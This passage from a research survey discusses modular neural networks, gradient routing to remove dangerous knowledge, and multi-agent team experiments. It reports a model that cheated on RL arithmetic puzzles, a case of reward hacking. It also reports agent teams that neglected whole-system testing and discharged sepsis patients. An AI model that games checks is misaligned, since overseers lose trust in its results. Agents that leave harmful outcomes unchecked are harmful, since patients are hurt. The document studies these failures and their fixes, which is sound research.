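A fault stays local only if the neighbouring modules can cope with bad input. Suppose the first module reports a temperature of 98 degrees without saying that the scale is Fahrenheit. A risk module that rejects impossible values stops the error there, while one that reads the figure as Celsius passes on a false alarm. Engineers often add a backup module too, but it helps much less if both modules tend to fail on the same cases. If each fails with probability f, and a share β of those failures has a common cause, both fail with probability of about

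βf + ((1 − β)f)².

If two modules each fail in 1% of cases and their failures have no common causes, both fail together in 1 case in 10,000. If a tenth of each module's failures have a common cause that affects both, they fail together in about 11 cases in 10,000. Two modules built on the same language model, or two driving systems that share an encoder, could easily have that proportion of their failures in common.

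Limiting a module's access follows a rule from computer security called least privilege, which gives a program or user only the permissions the job requires. A module that decides on treatment, for example, doesn't need patients' names. This works only if the module can't get the restricted information or ability by another route. Ordinary software can enforce that for files and tools, but not easily for knowledge spread through a neural network's weights.

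Removal is the most demanding use of module boundaries. The harmful ability must depend on the module, with nothing else in the system able to take over, and the useful abilities must not depend on it. A removable domain expert like those in FlexOlmo comes close to meeting these conditions because its owner trains it separately on known data, but most parts of an ordinary network don't. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), networks are not organised in a way that allows precise removal, and a few steps of further training reverse the effects of current methods for making a finished model "unlearn" something.

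### Building up or taking apart

Daniel Filan, who later worked on finding clusters in trained networks, hoped that people could make whole networks understandable. In *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment*, he proposed that developers check before deployment whether a system could cause human extinction and might try to. He wanted training to push networks towards a structure that people can understand, ideally with little or no loss of performance. He thought this was the right lesson to draw from Sutton's essay, because people would not have to design the structure by hand.

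Rohin Shah agreed that the research was worthwhile but doubted that it would prevent a catastrophe in this way. He argued that even in the best case, where the network is cleanly modular, the work of understanding it grows in proportion to its size. He suggested that a network people understand could cost 100 times as much as one they don't, which seemed prohibitive to him.

Filan agreed that a hundredfold cost was probably too much, but he thought the figure was an overestimate if it came from past work on image classifiers, because researchers had since learned what to look for. He also expected training costs to grow faster than the size of the network, which would make understanding a smaller share of the total. Shah answered that past work implied a far higher figure. An image classifier cost about $50 to train, and researchers had spent perhaps ten person-years studying one. At $250,000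 per person-year, that is $2.5 million, or 50,000 times the cost of training. Shah's estimate predates the use of language models to describe a network's parts.

Shah and Filan also disagreed about how useful an explanation of a module is. Shah pointed out that any simplified description leaves things out, and that the omissions can hide a danger. Filan answered that once people have a description under which a module would be safe, they can train the module to match it more closely. If they do this for each module independently, the remaining errors should be unrelated and should lower performance rather than add up to a disaster. This argument again assumes independence, an assumption that is weakest where modules share data or come from the same original model.

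Another participant objected that engineers understand each part of a laptop well because they developed laptops over many years, and that people could understand networks in the same way. Shah took this to mean training small modules, working out how each one functions, and using them to build larger ones. He agreed that this would give real understanding but thought it would be uncompetitive, because developing modules one at a time gives up the advantages of end-to-end training. He compared Filan's proposal to a laptop that falls out of the sky before anyone has made one, which might have tidy parts, but people would still have to find out what they do.

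Shah suggested a compromise in which developers train a moderately capable system end-to-end, study its modules, and then use those modules in training a more capable one. Later evidence gives his objection some support. Pressure during training produced modules in small networks, but Gao and colleagues still needed about a day to explain each simple circuit in their sparse models.

### Choosing where a network learns

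People may not need to understand a module if they only want to be able to remove it. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues let the data decide which weights change. In the simplest version of the idea, training on an example z changes a weight w by

−η m<sub>w</sub>(z) ∂L(z)/∂w,

where L is the error, η sets the size of the step, and m<sub>w</sub>(z) is a switch that people set to 1 or 0. Ordinary training has every switch at 1. To store virology in one region of the network, developers set the switch to 0 for all weights outside that region whenever the text is about viruses. The whole network can still help to predict the text, but only the chosen region learns from it. Afterwards, developers delete the region.

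Cloud and colleagues first tried their method on a network that compresses images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then redraws the images from those numbers. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and the digits 5 to 9 to the last 16. A separate network that received only the last 16 numbers could redraw 5 to 9, but it drew nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4.

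The method worked less cleanly on a language model with 0.7 billion weights. The researchers routed only 20 words and word pieces related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome". Deleting the region hurt the model's performance on ordinary web text at least as much as on text about dangerous biology, so they had to repair the model with a little more training. After that repair and some retraining on two biology documents, the model's error was still 0.182 higher than before on the biology text and only 0.032 higher on ordinary text. The results depended heavily on which data the researchers routed, where they sent it and how strongly.

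More usefully, Cloud and colleagues found that routing some of the data also moved related but unlabelled knowledge to the chosen region, an effect they called absorption. Once that region has learned something about viruses, it also helps to predict unlabelled text about them. This leaves less error for training to correct, so there is less pressure on the rest of the network to learn the same thing.

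### What remains after removal

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured absorption by training models on stories in English and Spanish. They reserved a small part of the network for Spanish but left a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. So only about 0.7% of what the model could have learned from the unlabelled text ended up in the rest of the network. This share fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million weights, though all of these models are tiny.

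They then trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. They compared it with models trained on text filtered to exclude biology. At any given level of general ability, the routed model was worse at biology than the filtered ones, probably because articles on other subjects contain biology that the filter missed. The damage to general knowledge was equivalent to losing about 5% of the training compute.

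The researchers also retrained each model on biology until it matched a model from which nobody had removed anything.

| How biology was kept out | Biology text needed to relearn it |
|---|---|
| Unlearning applied to a finished model | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 million tokens |
| Gradient routing | 92 million tokens |

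Slow relearning suggests that the knowledge was mostly gone and not just suppressed. Removing knowledge doesn't prevent a model from using information that someone supplies in a prompt.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several removable modules in one model. Each layer has a core network E<sub>1</sub> that is always on and a small extra module for each restricted subject. Its output is

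h<sub>out</sub> = Σ<sub>i</sub> m<sub>i</sub> E<sub>i</sub>(h<sub>in</sub>),

where m<sub>i</sub> is 1 if module i is switched on and 0 if it is off. For text on a restricted subject, that subject's module always learns, and the core learns only some of the time. For general text, training occasionally switches on a random module so that the core works with or without it. The researchers used four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Four modules give 16 possible combinations from one training run, where filtering would need 16 runs. A vetted laboratory could then have virology switched on while everyone else has it off.

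In a model with 800 million weights, switching off a module removed its subject nearly as well as never training on that subject, and the model's general performance stayed close to an ordinary model's. When the researchers hid the labels of half the data, their method removed the subjects better than filtering did. But they hid labels at random, and real labeling mistakes are more likely to fall on the same difficult kinds of text. Their relearning test was also gentler than the one on Wikipedia. It used only about half a million tokens, and they expect that even filtered models would partly recover the subjects if trained on many more.

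Switching off a module can also leave much of the ability in place. Roland and colleagues express performance as the share of an ordinary model's training that would give the same result. In a test on children's stories, the score for stories about deadlines was 0.61 with the module off and 0.65 with filtering, so both models could predict such stories about as well as an ordinary model more than 60% of the way through its training. This is presumably because other stories teach most of the same skills. On virology, the gap between models with and without the subject widened as they grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights. But the researchers also note in their summary that larger models were still better at the removed subject in absolute terms, and a model's danger depends on its absolute ability. Anthropic, the AI company that collaborated on the work, has not used the method in its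 production models and is unsure whether it ever will.

Routing can isolate behaviour as well as knowledge. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion weights on arithmetic puzzles that it could also pass by cheating. An automatic check detected one kind of cheating, and those attempts updated only a removable set of weights. Deleting those weights reduced cheating of every kind to almost nothing, and the share of puzzles the model solved honestly was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. In some other tests, the model lost part of the skill it was meant to learn, possibly because that part was stored in the deleted weights.

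### Eight modules and nobody in charge of the whole

The hospital program from the start of this section resembles one that AI agents built in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026). Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues gave the job either to a single agent or to a team with one manager and eight programmers, all using the same model. The manager divided the work into eight modules, and each programmer built one.

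The instructions said the program should catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average, but these goals conflict. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% means treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of at least $1,445 per patient. Staying within the budget means treating at most 14, which misses at least half of the cases. The agents had to decide how much to favour safety.

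For all five Anthropic models tested, the program written by a team of agents caught fewer sepsis cases than the one written by a single agent. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, about 35 for two other models, and 5 and 1 for the remaining two. Greater capability didn't always widen the gap. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others.

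Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a shared problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the assembled program, to notice that it was sending sick patients home, and to try to fix it when they did notice. Working within module boundaries means staying within an assigned task, which is normally good behaviour, but here it left nobody looking after the result.

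They tried several remedies. The table gives average results for the sepsis task across models, and the last column gives the share of each gain that disappears in a comparison of runs with the same record of testing, noticing and fixing.

| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught, compared with the plain team | Share explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 points | 84% |
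| Team with a group chat | 12.5 points (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 points | 6% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 points | 76% |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 points | 62% |

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, and was responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any file. The document, which the manager wrote before dividing the work, hardly affected whether agents tested anything, but it seems to have made each agent more cautious within its own module. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system.

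The explanation is plausible but not fully established. A language model labelled the agents' behaviour, and it was given each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels even though it had to quote evidence. The same behaviours explained the gap much less clearly in the news task. A program that treats everyone would get a perfect safety score, so the score measures caution, not the program's quality. Still, people who had tested only the single agent would have badly misjudged how cautious a team of the same agents would be.

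### Separate agents, shared resources

The agents in that experiment had common goals. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each serve a different person but draw on the same resource. Across 77 scenarios, it compared teams of such agents with a single coordinator that received everyone's requests. These are the results for Claude Opus 5 when the agents in a team could message one another. The scores for computing and code are shares of the best achievable result. The clinic's score is the share of urgent patients booked in time without leaving a displaced patient unbooked.

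| Shared resource | Coordinator | Team | What helped the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | 64% | 30% | A lead who ranks jobs by value |
| Queue for adding code before a deadline | 92% | 81% | Telling every agent the order of priority |
| Full appointment calendar at a clinic | 84% | 71% | Instructions to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from any caller |

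With these changes, teams of Opus 5 agents generally matched or beat the coordinator, except in the largest groups sharing a computing budget. Using separate agents was therefore not harmful in itself, but the teams lacked a rule for deciding whose request came first. Larger teams also became passive. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything about the computing budget fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen.

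More communication did not always help. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents did better without direct messages (81.0%) than with them (69.5%), because they could still read shared patient notes. In a fourth environment, agents placed group food orders and travel bookings in which one user had made a particular request, sometimes for a medical reason. Someone had nearly always sent the request to the agent that completed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent finished before the message arrived. An interface rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of Opus 5's failed orders without requiring better agents, compared with 46% when the researchers reran the orders without the rule.

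Identical agents also tend to make identical choices. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents each chose between two services. The group finished all eight jobs if at least six agents asked one service and at least two asked the other. Groups did markedly better when each agent received a different random number than when all nine received the same one, although the agents chose each service about equally often overall. Testing one agent alone could not reveal this problem, because its choice is a mistake only when the other agents make the same choice.

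A coordinator or a powerful lead avoids many of these failures, but it also sees everyone's requests and can direct everyone's work. That gives up some of the benefit of limited access and makes the coordinator or lead more like the overseer Ngo warned about.

### Which benefits depend on people drawing the boundary?

Limiting access to a chosen ability, or removing it, depends most on people, because someone has to decide what to restrict before training can store it separately. But people don't have to design the module's inner workings. In gradient routing, they label some of the data and reserve some weights, and training forms the module. A boundary found by training could serve the same purpose only if it happened to surround the ability people want to control. Even then, a group of experts that can handle virology on its own, like the subsets of EMO, may not contain all the model's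 knowledge of virology. Developers have to test and retrain the rest of the model before they can rely on the removal.

Testing a module separately requires a description of its job, but people can write that description after training has produced the module. If the module behaves as described on new inputs, it doesn't matter who chose the boundary.

Containing faults depends even less on human design. Engineers can feed a module wrong values, switch it off, or replace its output with the output it gave in another case, then measure how far the resulting errors spread. A learned boundary that passes these tests protects the system better than a designed one that fails them. Engineers also have to test the assembled system under realistic conditions and repeat all the tests after retraining.
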